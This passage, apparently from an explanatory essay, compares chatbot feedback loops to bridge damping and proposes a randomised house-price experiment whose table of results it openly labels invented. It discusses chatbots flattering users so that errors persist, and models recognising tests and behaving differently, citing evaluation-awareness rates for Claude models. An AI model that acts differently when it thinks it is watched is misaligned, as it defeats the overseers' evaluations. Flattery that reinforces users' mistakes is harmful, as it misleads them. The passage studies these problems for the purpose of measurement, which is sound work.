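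Chatbot developers usually know less about what to watch for. The number of complaints may stay low until a loop is close to instability, just as the sway stayed small with 165 walkers. How long mistakes go uncorrected would be a better warning sign. If users once corrected a typical error within two messages and now take six, damping has probably fallen, even if the number of errors hasn't changed. Users leaving can distort the figures, because those who remain may be the ones who like being flattered.

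Developers could also break a feedback loop for randomly chosen users, for example by switching off a chatbot's memory for 5% of those who agree to take part. If the two groups came to differ over several months, memory would be the likely cause. Most incident records lack such a comparison.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a scale model of a bridge deck in a wind tunnel, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, points out that the behaviour can get better or worse. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

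The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models after their interactions whether they had been in a test. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. These are not the newest models, but the opposite trends are a problem for developers who rely on unprompted mentions. One scoring rule, reproduced in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), gives ten out of ten if the model says outright that it is in a safety test. Opus 4.6 could look less aware than Opus 4.5 on that kind of measure.

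Making tests more realistic can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compared the UK AI Security Institute's test scenarios with records of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding agent. A task that looks artificial to the model does not always spoil a test. If the task is also common in real use, the model will be just as likely to treat it as a test there.

Models may be especially likely to recognise tests of feedback, because a deliberate push can look artificial. If a model detects that a mistake was planted, it may correct the mistake more carefully than usual, and the test will overestimate the damping.

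### A displace-and-release test for a chatbot

Researchers have already tested planners for self-driving cars by pushing a simulated car off course, for example by turning it 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction. The following chatbot test is an inference from bridge practice, and all its results are invented.

The researchers recruit people to estimate the prices of houses that have recently sold. Half of them, chosen at random, first see a valuation that is $10,000 too high, and the others see an accurate one. Each person then discusses the house with the chatbot for ten rounds and writes down an estimate before each message. The researchers don't intervene again. In each round, the difference between the two groups' average estimates shows how much the high valuation still affects them. Any bias the chatbot adds equally to both groups cancels out.

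A setting for how readily the chatbot agrees with its user corresponds to wind speed. The researchers test settings 1 to 3, and the last row is a prediction.

| Setting | Loop gain per round | Left of $10,000 after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | $3,300 | $1,100 |
| 2 | 0.88 | $5,300 | $2,800 |
| 3 | 0.96 | $8,200 | $6,600 |
| 4 (predicted) | 1.04 | $12,200 | $14,800 |

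The gain rises by 0.08 with each setting, so it should reach 1 at a setting of about 3.5. The researchers can estimate this limit without putting anyone through an unstable conversation. The estimate assumes that the gain keeps rising at the same rate. At Tacoma, the damping didn't change at a constant rate, because a light wind added damping before a stronger one removed it, so the researchers should take several measurements close to the expected limit.

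If individual estimates vary by about $15,000 around each group's average, 400 people in each group would give the gain at setting 3 a standard error of about 0.015, small enough to distinguish 0.96 from 1. With two groups at each of three settings, the test would need 2,400 people, roughly twice as many as took part in the British medical study described earlier.

Two more groups would help explain the result. One would revise their estimates for ten rounds without a chatbot, like a bridge deck released in still air. The other would receive replies the chatbot had written for someone else discussing the same house, so the chatbot could not react to them. If the push lasted just as long in this second group, the chatbot's reactions to the user would not be what sustained it.

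The researchers should also vary the size of the push. In a simple loop, the same share of any push remains after each round, but people may catch a $50,000 error when they would miss a $10,000 one. The opposite can happen with beliefs. In the mathematical model of a flattering chatbot, a small doubt may fade while a larger one grows.

House prices are a fairly harmless subject, and the researchers can tell everyone the true price at the end. They could not ethically push a vulnerable person towards a delusion to see whether it grew. To test that feedback loop, they would need simulated users, whose reactions they would first have to check against records of real conversations.
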